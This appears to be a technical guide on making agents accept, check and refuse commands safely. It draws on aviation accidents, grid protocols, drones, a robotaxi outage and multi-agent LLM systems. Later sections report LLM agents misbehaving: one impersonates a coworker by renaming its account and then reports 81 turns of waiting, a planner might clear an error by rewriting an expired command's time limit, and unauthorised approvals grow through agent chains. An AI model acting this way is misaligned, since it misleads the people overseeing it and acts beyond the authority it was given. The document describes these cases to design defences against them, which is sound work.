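A 10 per cent chance of repetition makes the remaining risk about six times as large as it would be with independent sources. At 50 per cent, the second report only halves the risk. Designers rarely know $c$, so they should choose sources that work in different ways. The missile warning system used satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor and radar to track the missile itself. In the warehouse, it is better to check a camera with a laser scanner than with a second camera under the same lights, and better to check a language model's answer with a different model than by asking the first one again. Different models may still have learned the same mistakes, so designers can't assume that $c$ is zero for them.

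Distrust can also cause an accident if the receiver dismisses a true warning. Hart and Goldwater were impressed by how quickly the command posts recognised the false data, but asked whether their staff could have dealt with a real attack that followed it. The staff held 78 conferences in 1979, and another 69 in the first half of 1980, about detections that might have threatened North America. None of the detections was an attack, so anyone who learned only from that record would dismiss the next detection.

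Bayes' rule shows why even a good sensor produces many false warnings. If one aisle in ten is blocked, a "blocked" message from the map service raises the belief that an aisle is blocked to 0.84, so about one such warning in six is false. If only one aisle in 1,000 is blocked, the same message raises the belief to 0.047, and 95 per cent of the warnings are false. A worker who sees those figures may well start to ignore the warnings. But the planner should keep robots out of an aisle once the belief reaches 0.005, and 0.047 is more than nine times that threshold, so the planner should act on the warning even though it is probably false.

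The receiver should therefore require less evidence for a cautious, reversible action than for a dangerous one. SAC's crews could start their engines on a doubtful warning because they could switch them off again, and Hart and Goldwater defended the decision as prudent. A robot can stop after a single unverified "blocked" message and wait for an independent "clear" message before it moves. Someone still has to monitor how often it stops, because a robot that keeps stopping at a crossing gets in the way of the others, and staff who are tired of the stops may switch the warnings off.

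## Keep unsafe commands from being carried out

Stopping in response to a doubtful warning usually does little harm, but most commands require the receiver to do something riskier than stopping. After an analyst lists the unsafe control actions, the designer has to choose guards against them based on how each command became unsafe.

| How the command becomes unsafe | Warehouse example | Main guard |
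|---|---|---|
| It is wrong when the sender issues it | The planner orders robot B to reverse while a worker stands behind it | A safety check by the receiver |
| It changes on the way | "Reverse two metres" arrives as "reverse ten metres" | Checksum, readback |
| It reaches the wrong agent | B acts on a "reverse" meant for robot A | Identifiers, readback |
| The receiver reads it more widely than the sender meant | The planner gives B a route out of aisle 7, and B takes this as an order to leave now | Fixed wording |
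| Events overtake it | The space behind B was empty when the planner sent "reverse", but a worker has since walked up | An expiry time |
| Another command contradicts it | The planner orders B to reverse while a supervisor with a handheld remote orders it to stop | An order of precedence |

### Tenerife, March 1977

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on the runway at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife, and 583 people died. A bomb at Las Palmas had diverted both aircraft there. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, so the controllers had to send both along the runway itself, and low cloud then hid them from the tower. The FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, an account by the US aviation regulator, includes the cockpit transcripts:

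1. The KLM aircraft turned at the end of the runway while the Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing along it. KLM's copilot told the tower that they were ready for take-off and waiting for their clearance.
2. The controller replied with a route clearance, which gave a beacon, a height and a "right turn after takeoff". It did not give permission to take off.
3. The copilot repeated the route correctly and added "we're now at takeoff". While he was still speaking, the captain released the brakes.
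4. The controller understood that KLM was in position and waiting. He answered "Okay", and two seconds later "Stand by for takeoff ... I will call you".
5. At the same moment, Pan Am's crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two calls interfered with each other, and KLM's crew heard a shrill noise for almost four seconds.
6. KLM's flight engineer caught a later exchange and asked whether Pan Am was clear of the runway. The captain answered "Oh, yes", and about 13 seconds later the aircraft collided.

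The captain had taken a route clearance as permission to take off. *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, identified his actions as the fundamental cause, beginning with the take-off without clearance. But the radio message "we're now at takeoff" would have misled almost anybody. When the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first listened to the tower recording together, hardly any of them understood from it that the aircraft was already moving.

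The Spanish investigators recommended standard, unequivocal language and exact compliance with clearances. They also wanted controllers to keep the word "take-off" out of route clearances and to leave time between the route clearance and the permission to take off. International phraseology now reserves "take-off" for giving or cancelling that permission and uses "departure" otherwise. A warehouse designer can do the same by giving "here is your route" and "go" different message types, so that no route message can start a robot.

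### Readback

In a readback, the receiver repeats a command so that the sender can correct it. International rules now require pilots to read back every clearance to enter, cross, land on or take off from a runway. The best measurements of how well this works come from air traffic control. Cardosi (1993), in *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, examined 47 hours of radio recordings from eight American control centres:

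| Event | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances | 3,576 | |
| Wrong readbacks | 27 | 0.76% of clearances |
| Wrong readbacks that the controller missed | 3 | 11% of wrong readbacks |
| Pilot answered with a different call sign from the one the controller used | 29 | 0.8% of clearances |

Only about one clearance in 1,200 therefore led to an uncorrected readback error. The catch rate of 89 per cent is uncertain because it rests on only 27 errors, and the true share that controllers miss could be anywhere from 2 to 29 per cent. Cardosi also cites a study by Morrow, Lee and Rodvold of radio traffic near airports, in which controllers repaired only half the errors. Call-sign mismatches were harder to catch than mistakes in content, with only 39 per cent corrected.

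Two short commands are often safer than one long one, because errors become more common as commands get longer. The error rate for clearances doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent when they grew from three pieces of information to four. Clearances with five or more pieces made up 4 per cent of the total but accounted for 26 per cent of the errors.

Sending the text over a data link avoids mishearing. It also reduces traffic on the voice channel, where calls can drown each other out, as they did at Tenerife. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) found in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* that 1.6 per cent of transmissions overlapped with another and 0.3 per cent were blocked. They point out that even with a data link, a controller can send a clearance by accident or to the wrong aircraft, and a pilot can misread one.

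One weakness of readback is that an exact echo can't reveal a misunderstanding of the instruction. At Tenerife, the copilot read back the route correctly, but the captain was wrong about what the route clearance allowed. Robot B should instead send back what it is about to do, such as "I will start now and reverse from the 16-metre mark to the 12-metre mark", so that the planner can compare this with what it intended.

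The captain also started to move before the controller could object. If the receiver acts unless somebody corrects it, a lost correction has the same effect as approval.

### Select before operate

Operators of electricity grids deal with that problem by making the receiver wait. Opening the wrong circuit breaker can black out a district or electrocute a repair crew, so many grid protocols split the command in two:

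1. The control centre sends "select breaker 12, open".
2. The device checks that it can carry out the command and that nobody else has selected the breaker. It reserves the breaker and replies.
3. The control centre compares the reply with its intention and sends "operate".
4. The device acts only if "operate" matches the selection and arrives before a timer runs out. Otherwise it drops the selection and does nothing.

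Message damage can now cause a wrong operation only if it changes both messages in matching ways. The reservation also prevents two controllers from operating the same machine at once, which was one of the dangers in the quarry handover. If the network loses either message, the breaker stays as it was.

The method can't catch a wrong intention. If the control centre wrongly believes that breaker 12 feeds an empty building, it will select and operate the breaker without a mismatch. The situation may also change between the two messages, so the timer should be short. Because the extra exchange takes time, the method is unsuitable for urgent commands such as "stop", which should always work at the first attempt.

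### Überlingen, July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people on board died. Each aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two such systems detect a conflict, they coordinate by radio so that one crew receives an order to climb and the other an order to descend. Engineers call such an order a resolution advisory. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau, gives the sequence:

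| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders a quick descent | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders a climb just as the crew begins to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot obeys |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
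| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb, but the crew continues down | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

Either order alone would probably have kept the aircraft apart. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet, and if either had stayed there, the other would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. They collided because both descended, the Boeing's crew obeying the machine and the Tupolev's crew obeying the controller.

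The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, but the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The wording of the operations manual supported the instructor, since it gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions.

The controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, and he noticed the conflict too late. He did not know that TCAS had issued orders, because no system sent them to him automatically. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone, but could not get through.

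### Which command wins

In January 2001, before Überlingen, two airliners had nearly collided over Japan after a controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS. ICAO (2002), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reminded governments in a letter after Überlingen that under its 1997 training objectives, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS in a conflict. But a precedence rule works only if every agent has the same one, and the BFU found the international regulations incomplete and partly contradictory, while the Tupolev's manual contained the opposite rule.

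In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots follow the advisory whether a contrary instruction comes before, during or after it. ICAO tightened its procedures in 2003. Under the new text in its manual, pilots must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings rank above TCAS. Once the pilot has reported an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) confirms that the rule still applies.

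ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives two reasons for putting the system's advisory ahead of the controller's instruction. The controller may not know about the advisory, and the advisories in the two aircraft complement each other, so disobeying one can bring the aircraft together. FlightGlobal also reported that the controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate. For these reasons, priority goes to the source that has the most recent information and has coordinated its order with the other party, regardless of seniority.

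For robot B, a workable order would be:

1. B's own collision check
2. "Stop" from anybody on the approved list
3. Movement orders from the supervisor's remote
4. Movement orders from the planner

The designer also has to decide how long an order takes priority over others. If the supervisor's "stop" expires when the next message arrives, the planner's "reverse" will override it. The "stop" should hold until the supervisor releases it, and B should tell the planner about it immediately. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the advisory, only 13 seconds before the collision, and the controller missed the call. The BFU therefore asked ICAO to develop automatic transmission of advisories to controllers.

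Even when a rule is clear, people do not always follow it. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 collision-avoidance advisories recorded by radar over Europe in 12 months. Drozdowski and Michalski's magazine article about the study, *What's Going On Up There?*, classed only 38 per cent as followed. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the pilots' and controllers' federations, IFALPA and IFATCA, added that 34 per cent of responses went in the opposite direction.

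The 38 per cent figure probably makes pilots look worse than they are. It appears to come from a check eight seconds after the advisory. ICAO allows a pilot five seconds to react, and reaching a descent of 1,500 feet a minute takes another 3.1 seconds at the expected acceleration. A pilot in level flight who did everything right would therefore be slightly too late, and one who had to reverse a climb would be later still. But almost a third of advisories were still not flown correctly after 12 seconds, which is hard to excuse. Airbus offers an autopilot function that helps crews follow the advisory, so a surprised pilot has less to do.

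### Commands that expire

A command depends on facts that go out of date, so it needs a time after which the receiver must not start it. The designer can calculate this from the hazard. Suppose the warehouse now has a camera that covers aisle 7 and both its ends. At 10:00:00, the camera shows nobody within 12 metres of the path that B will reverse along. At a walking speed of 1.5 metres a second, nobody can reach the path for eight seconds. The move takes five seconds, so B has to start within three:

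$$t_{\text{latest start}} = t_{\text{observed}} + \frac{D}{w} - T = 10{:}00{:}00 + \frac{12}{1.5} - 5 = 10{:}00{:}03$$

Here $D$ is the distance to the nearest place where a person could be, $w$ is a person's speed and $T$ is the duration of the move. The calculation starts from the observation. If the planner takes two seconds to decide, B has one second left. If the planner takes four seconds, it has to look again before giving the order.

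Aviation needs the same protection for text messages. A data link can hold a clearance in a queue and deliver it after the controller has changed the plan. The aircraft's equipment can use the time stamp to mark a message as late if it is older than a set limit, so the crew can check with the controller by voice before acting.

An expiry time does not help if the situation changes within the permitted period, for example if somebody runs. It also depends on accurate clocks. If the limit is too short for the network's delays, B will refuse many safe orders, and staff may lengthen the limit until it protects nobody. A continuing permission, such as "you may use aisle 7", needs an end time as well as a latest start time. A "stop" command should have neither an end time nor a latest start time.

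### Commands that are safe to repeat

If the planner repeats a command because an acknowledgement got lost, "go to the 12-metre mark" does no harm, unlike "reverse two metres". Engineers call a command of the harmless kind *idempotent*. For a command $f$ and a state $x$,

$$f(f(x)) = f(x)$$

A designer can usually give a command this property by having the sender name the desired end state instead of the change.

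This protects only against a command that is repeated before any other command arrives. If the planner sends B to the 12-metre mark and then to the 20-metre mark, and a copy of the first order arrives last, B will drive back to 12 metres. B still needs sequence numbers to reject the old copy.

Some actions, such as paying a supplier, do harm if repeated. For these, the sender attaches a unique number to the request, and the receiver ignores any request whose number it has already processed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* why this is less reliable with language models. When a model retries, it rewrites the request and may change the content, so a number derived from the content may not match the original. They also report that an agent restored from a saved state can repeat payments it has already made. An ordinary program should therefore assign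 the number before the model writes anything, and keep it outside the state that a restart rolls back.

### A safety check by the receiver

None of these guards stops a recent, clear, correctly addressed order that was wrong from the start, so the receiver needs its own limits, which no command can override. In the usual arrangement, which engineers call *runtime assurance*, a simple, well-tested monitor checks the commands that a more complex controller sends to the machine. Before each step, the monitor checks whether a backup action, such as braking, would still keep the machine safe after that step. If not, it triggers the backup immediately.

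For a robot and an approaching worker, the monitor can use the distance needed to stop:

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} + w\left(t_r + \frac{v}{a}\right)$$

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers while it reacts and brakes, and the last is the distance the worker covers in the same time. With a speed $v$ of 1 metre per second, a reaction time $t_r$ of 0.2 seconds, a deceleration $a$ of 1 metre per second squared and a walking speed $w$ of 1.5 metres per second, $d$ is 2.5 metres. B must brake as soon as it detects a person closer than $d$, whatever command the planner has sent. A real design would add a margin for sensor error.

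The monitor works whatever the planner's reasons are, and even if the language model that produced them is unreliable, so it is probably the most valuable guard against an unpredictable sender. But it can enforce only limits it can measure. Robot B had no rear sensor, so no formula could have protected the worker in aisle 7. The designer has to fit a rear scanner or forbid B to reverse in any aisle where people walk.

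The monitor also covers only the hazards its designer thought of. A collision check won't stop B if the planner orders it to block a fire exit. Somebody has to make sure the monitor is on, too. Michalski and Drozdowski found aircraft flying every day with TCAS out of service or set to give warnings but no advisories.

### An acceptance rule for robot B

With a rear scanner fitted, robot B could apply the following procedure to every command:

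1. If the message is "stop" and comes from a sender on the approved list, stop at once and skip the remaining steps.
2. Check that the message names B as its receiver and that the sender has authority to order this kind of move.
3. Check the command number. If B has already carried out that command, report the earlier result again and do nothing more. If the number is older than that of the last accepted command, refuse.
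4. Check that the latest start time has not passed.
5. Check that no higher-ranking order is in force.
6. Send back the intended move and wait for "proceed". Then repeat steps 4 and 5.
7. Check that the scanner shows enough free space. Start, and continue checking until the move is complete.
8. If any check fails, stay in place and tell the planner which one.

Suppose the planner sends command 118, "reverse to the 12-metre mark of aisle 7, start by 10:00:03". In one case it arrives promptly, and in the other the radio network delays it by nine seconds.

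| Step | Prompt delivery | Late delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 10:00:00.3 | 10:00:09.0 |
| 2. Receiver and authority | Correct | Correct |
| 3. Number | 118 follows 117 | 118 follows 117 |
| 4. Latest start | 2.7 seconds left | Passed six seconds ago |
| 5. Higher-ranking order | None | Not reached |
| 6. Readback | The planner answers "proceed" at 10:00:00.9 | Not reached |
| 7. Free space | 6 metres, and B needs 2.5 | Not reached |
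| Result | B finishes by 10:00:05.9, before anybody could reach its path | B stays in place and reports "118 refused, too late" |

The late command is undamaged, reaches the right robot and has the expected number, so its only fault is its age. If B's clock were more than six seconds slow, the command would also pass step 4. The planner could then still withhold "proceed" after the readback, and, as a last safeguard, the scanner could detect the worker.

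After a refusal, the planner should look at the aisle again and issue a new command. It must not resend the old one with a later time limit. A planner built on a language model might do this, because changing the field that caused an error is the quickest way to clear it. The program that issues commands should therefore calculate the limit from the camera's time stamp and not let the model write it.

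### Authority between language-model agents

Robot B can read the sender and the message type from fixed fields, but a language model gets everything as text. That is how the planner could read the maintenance agent's private note about moving robot B as an order. Rewording the note would help only a little. The surrounding program should record which channel each piece of text came from, and that channel should determine the text's authority.

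A claim of approval is especially easy to misread, because it can gain strength each time an agent passes it on:

| Sender | Message |
|---|---|
| User | "Aisle 7 could do with a clear-out at some point." |
| Maintenance agent | "The user wants aisle 7 cleared." |
| Planner | "The user approved clearing aisle 7 today." |
| Disposal agent | "Approved: scrap everything in aisle 7." |

A passing remark can become an order to destroy stock as it moves through a chain of agents, even if none of them lies. In FIPA's terms, "the user approved this" is an *inform*. It may be false, and even if it is true, it doesn't carry the user's authority.

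Two leading AI companies have published norms on this point. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source. The 2025 versions put OpenAI's own rules first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool results, quoted text and attached files have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. A source with authority can explicitly delegate some of it, as when a user asks the model to follow the steps in a file.

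Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude takes instructions from its principals: Anthropic, the operator who deploys it and the user. It treats instructions from any other agent as information. When Claude directs other agents, it acts as their operator or user, and it treats the results they return as information too. If an agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved the action. It should check consequential approvals against other information, particularly if the action is harmful or irreversible.

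Both documents describe what the companies want their models to do, and a model may not always do it. A designer can enforce the same principle in ordinary software. Let $P_i$ be the set of actions that agent $i$ may order. A command that has passed through $k$ agents can then authorise at most

$$P = P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_k$$

Suppose the user is allowed to order both moves and scrapping, but the planner is allowed to order only moves. An order from the user that arrives through the planner can then start a move but can't scrap anything. This rule blocks the order in the table even if every agent in the chain believes it is genuine. It also blocks some orders that the user really gave, so the system needs a way to check with the user.

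### Confirming irreversible actions at the source

For an action that nobody can undo, the program should get the approval from the person who has the authority to give it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe the software around a language model as the place where its output becomes action, and where designers can put approval checkpoints. In the warehouse, a checkpoint could work like this:

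1. The disposal agent proposes to scrap 12 named pallets.
2. The program holds the action and shows the user the list of pallets, without the agent's summary or its reasons.
3. If the user agrees, the program creates an approval that is valid once, for those 12 pallets, for ten minutes.
4. The scrapping tool refuses to run without it. If the agent adds a thirteenth pallet, it needs a new approval.

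This is close to select before operate, with a person sending the second message. The program must also reach the right person. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, for a file location. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different coworker and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A display name that an agent can edit doesn't prove identity, so approvals should be tied to an account that the agents can't change.

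People approve commands carelessly if they have to approve too many. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of these systems. The designer should require human approval only for actions that are irreversible and costly, and make the rest reversible where possible, for example by moving pallets to a holding area for a week before scrapping them.

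### When refusal causes harm

Each of these checks gives the receiver another reason to refuse a command, and the receiver may be wrong. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* attributed 45 per cent of the cases in which crews did not follow a TCAS advisory to their having the other aircraft in sight. But the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and ICAO's manual warns that visual impressions can mislead, particularly at night. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's navigator expected the Boeing to pass beneath them.

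The warehouse can have the same problem with a dirty scanner. Suppose one reverse order in 1,000 is unsafe. The scanner detects 99 per cent of the people behind B, but also reports a person in 1 per cent of cases where nobody is there. Out of 100,000 orders:

| | Unsafe orders | Safe orders |
|---|---|---|
| B refuses | 99 | 999 |
| B obeys | 1 | 98,901 |

Most of B's refusals (91 per cent) are mistaken, as with warnings of rare blockages, but refusing is still worthwhile if a mistaken refusal causes only a minute's delay. If B is blocking a fire exit and the planner has ordered it to move, however, standing still is also dangerous, and B may be refusing because of a smear on the glass.

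In that situation B has better options than obeying fully or refusing outright. It can sound a warning and ask the planner to check the camera. It can also reverse at 0.3 metres a second, which reduces the distance it needs to stop for an approaching worker from 2.5 metres to about 0.9. The designer has to work out these responses in advance, because a robot with a faulty scanner is poorly equipped to judge whether its refusal is reasonable.

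How free an agent should be to refuse commands depends mainly on whether it can safely do nothing. A warehouse robot usually can, so it should refuse to move if it doubts the command, but stop when told to even if it has doubts. An airliner on a collision course can't, because refusing a collision-avoidance advisory keeps it on that course or sends it towards the other aircraft. Aviation rules therefore require pilots to follow the advisory at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

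Language-model agents may more often carry on when they should stop than refuse without good reason. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of them, the agents' own messages or observations contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Something flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents refuse needlessly, and a language model did the labelling. The results still suggest that a warning in the text is not enough. If an action fails a check, software should block it until the agent or a person has dealt with the reason.

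## Decide what agents do when messages stop

A receiver can't check a command that never arrives. If the planner's "stop" is lost, robot B's next move depends on what the designer decided beforehand.

### What silence can mean

If the map service sends messages only when an aisle changes, robot A can't tell why messages have stopped. Perhaps nothing has changed, but the service may have crashed, the radio link may be down, or A's receiver may have failed.

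A *heartbeat* is a short message that the sender transmits at fixed intervals even if it has no news, so the receiver can rule out a lack of news as the reason for silence. The receiver runs a *watchdog timer*, a countdown that restarts with each heartbeat. If the countdown reaches zero, the receiver starts a fallback, which is often to enter a *safe state*. This is a condition that the receiver can reach by itself and in which it does no harm, such as standing still. The receiver can do this without knowing whether the sender or the link has failed.

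A program can keep sending heartbeats after its main task has frozen. The map service should therefore send heartbeats from the process that updates the map and include the time of the latest camera image in each one.

A heartbeat also tests only one direction of a link. On 6 May 2017, an American MQ-9A military drone was approaching an airfield when interference from another drone on the ground blocked its downlink, the signal that carries its data to the crew. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*, the drone starts its lost-link procedure only when it loses the uplink, which carries the crew's commands. The crew could no longer see what the aircraft was doing, so they followed their emergency checklist and switched off the uplink to trigger the procedure.

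### How long the receiver can wait

The longest safe timeout depends on the space available. Suppose each heartbeat from the planner confirms that robot B has at least $D = 2.2$ metres of clear floor ahead. B travels at $v = 2$ metres a second, brakes at $a = 2$ metres a second squared and takes $t_r = 0.1$ seconds to react. Braking takes $v^2/2a = 1$ metre, which leaves 1.2 metres, or 0.6 seconds, for waiting and reacting. The timeout $T$ can therefore be at most

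$$T = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2a} - t_r = 1.1 - 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.5 \text{ s}$$

This assumes that heartbeats arrive instantly. If they can take 0.1 seconds, the limit falls to 0.4.

A shorter timeout is safer but causes more needless stops. With ten heartbeats a second and an independent 1 per cent chance of losing each one, B loses $k$ in a row about $36{,}000 \times 0.01^k$ times an hour. The last column of the table is for the same average loss, but with messages lost in bursts of five on average.

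| Timeout | Losses in a row | Stops an hour, independent losses | Stops an hour, losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 2 | 3.6 | 58 |
| 0.5 s | 5 | 0.000004 (one in about 32 years) | 29 |

The longer timeout eliminates almost all needless stops when losses are independent, but only halves them when losses come in bursts. B loses 360 messages an hour in both cases, but in the second case the losses come in 72 bursts, and 41 per cent of those last for at least five messages.

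It is more realistic to assume that messages are lost in bursts than that each loss is independent. A robot that drives behind steel shelving may lose every message until it comes out. *Adapting Time Headway in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control to Network Reliability* (Alsuhaim, Rayamajhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a consensus among researchers that losses between vehicles are not independent. A designer therefore has to measure how long the gaps last, because the average loss rate doesn't show their length.

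If many gaps exceed 0.5 seconds, B can wait longer only if it drives more slowly, because at its current speed it would run out of space. At 1 metre a second, the same formula allows a timeout of 1.85 seconds, and the bursts in the table would stop B less than twice an hour.

A known timeout also helps the planner when it stops hearing from B. Suppose the planner waits half a second and then stops sending heartbeats, as the drone's crew did with their uplink. B's timer runs out at most half a second later. Ignoring transmission delays, B will have stopped within 2.1 seconds of its last report, no more than 3.2 metres from the position it reported. The planner can keep other robots out of that area without contacting B.

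### What to do when the timer runs out

Standing still suits most warehouse robots, but other machines need different fallbacks.

| Fallback | What it requires | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A place where standing still harms nobody | The agent blocks a road or an exit |
| Continue the last plan for a set time | A plan that stays safe for that long | The situation changes during the gap |
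| Return to base | Fuel, a clear route and a reliable position | The agent follows an outdated route or misses the base |
| Use own sensors with wider margins | Sensors that can replace the messages | The extra margin takes time to open |

Vehicle platoons, groups of vehicles that drive close together, combine several of these. Each vehicle radios its acceleration to the one behind, so the follower can react before its own sensors detect a change. In the design that Alsuhaim and colleagues simulated, an update should arrive every 100 milliseconds. If one is missing, the follower keeps using the last value for up to 300 milliseconds, during which a car at 25 metres a second travels 7.5 metres. After that, the follower estimates the acceleration of the car ahead from its own measurements of distance and relative speed.

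*Robust model predictive cooperative adaptive cruise control subject to V2V impairments* attributes about 80 per cent of the follower's total control action to information received by radio, and points out that a follower that loses the radio can't instantly open the larger gap it now needs. For example, widening the gap from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds at 25 metres a second requires another 25 metres of road. A follower that drives 2 metres a second slower than the vehicle ahead needs 12.5 seconds to open it. Braking harder to save time creates a hazard for the vehicle behind. *Incentive-based Platoon Formation* (2024) lists two usual fallbacks: dissolving the platoon, or switching to adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance using only the vehicle's own sensors. It warns that an abrupt change may reduce safety in dense formations.

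Vehicles in a platoon do better to widen the gap between them before they lose contact completely. Alsuhaim and colleagues proposed adjusting the gap continuously to the length of recent bursts of lost messages. In their simulations, the platoon remained *string-stable*, meaning that a disturbance at the front didn't grow as it passed to the back. It also carried more traffic than a platoon with a fixed gap wide enough for the worst case. They have not shown that this works on a road, and a sudden total failure would still leave followers too close.

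Continuing the last plan can work well for a few seconds. In *Borrowed Eyes* (2026), a four-legged robot tracked a tiny drone with its camera and sent the drone its position. A step ladder and a cluttered background repeatedly interrupted the view. On one flight the drone had no position reports for 31.5 of 65 seconds but strayed at most 0.45 metres from its planned path. Each gap must have lasted less than 4 seconds, because a safety switch would otherwise have returned control to the laboratory's motion-capture system. A separate watchdog would have landed the drone after 4.5 seconds without any position data. In this small test, a wrong report did more harm than missing ones. On an earlier flight with a looser check on the camera's measurements, the system mistook the distance to the ladder for the distance to the drone and pulled the drone 0.68 metres off course.

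Following the last command after losing contact becomes dangerous without a time limit. The *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023) compares two drones. When contact is lost, one returns home or lands, while the other follows its last command until contact returns. If that command was to fly forward at 5 metres a second, the drone covers 300 metres in a minute.

Returning home also depends on what equipment still works. The *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel, 2025) reports that three of the six drone models assessed for this function couldn't return automatically. One of them, the Elios 2, also had the shortest radio range of the five models in a separate test, where it had contact at 600 metres but not at 700. The other three landed within 2 metres of the starting point when using GPS. When one of these, the Skydio X2D, navigated by camera and motion sensors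 instead, it landed 41 metres away. The testers ordered each return, so these figures don't show how reliably a drone starts one after losing contact.

The MQ-9A also had a return plan, but it was left over from the crew that had flown the drone before handing it over for landing. The new pilot tried to send an updated emergency route, and the screen briefly showed that it was transmitting, but the aircraft never received it. The pilot later edited the route twice without sending it again. When the crew cut the uplink, the drone followed the old route, which took it back towards the mission area with its downlink transmitters off. The new crew had also powered down the satellite modem, so nobody could take control by satellite. The drone ran out of fuel and crashed 2 hours and 13 minutes after it lost the downlink. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft had cost $10.3 million.

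A fallback plan therefore needs a readback, like any other command. The display confirmed only that the ground station had transmitted something. If the aircraft had sent back a copy of its stored route, the crew could have seen that it was the old one. Checking the route against the remaining fuel would also have revealed the problem.

Other people must also be able to predict the fallback. Researchers at the FAA suggested telling air traffic controllers about a lost link within two minutes, and planning no turn for at least four minutes after giving them the aircraft's route. This gives the controllers time to move other aircraft away.

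### When stopping is not safe

A drone that loses contact can't hover forever, and landing immediately may be no safer than hovering. CHIRP's *AAIB-27040 accident report extract* describes a police drone that drifted out of sight over the English town of Poole in strong wind and then lost contact. When its battery ran low, it started to land automatically, hit the wall of a house and came to rest on a balcony. The landing function worked, but nothing ensured that the ground below was clear.

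The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 shows the problem on a larger scale. Waymo's remote staff were late in confirming that its cars could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out, although the cars hadn't lost contact with the company. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission that a car waits until somebody deals with its request, which usually happens promptly. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service.

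Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars. Waymo also pointed out that some of the stops came from ordinary congestion and weren't at dark signals. The delayed confirmations therefore explain some of the 1,593 stops, but the published figures don't show how many.

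SFCTA reported that people still had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and that they blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the electrical substation fire that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the channel for reporting blocked roads failed at the same time as the channel for clearing them.

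The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. Asking a person for help was a sensible fallback for one confused car but a poor one for several hundred, because a team of any fixed size can fall behind quickly when every car needs help for the same reason. If staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 70 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour a new request has to wait five minutes. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when a single event, here the power cut, defeats many safeguards at once.

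Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is fair about the decision to keep the service running until almost six o'clock, but the cars were also designed to wait for an answer, with no better option if it didn't come. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so somebody might have to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately may struggle to do this.

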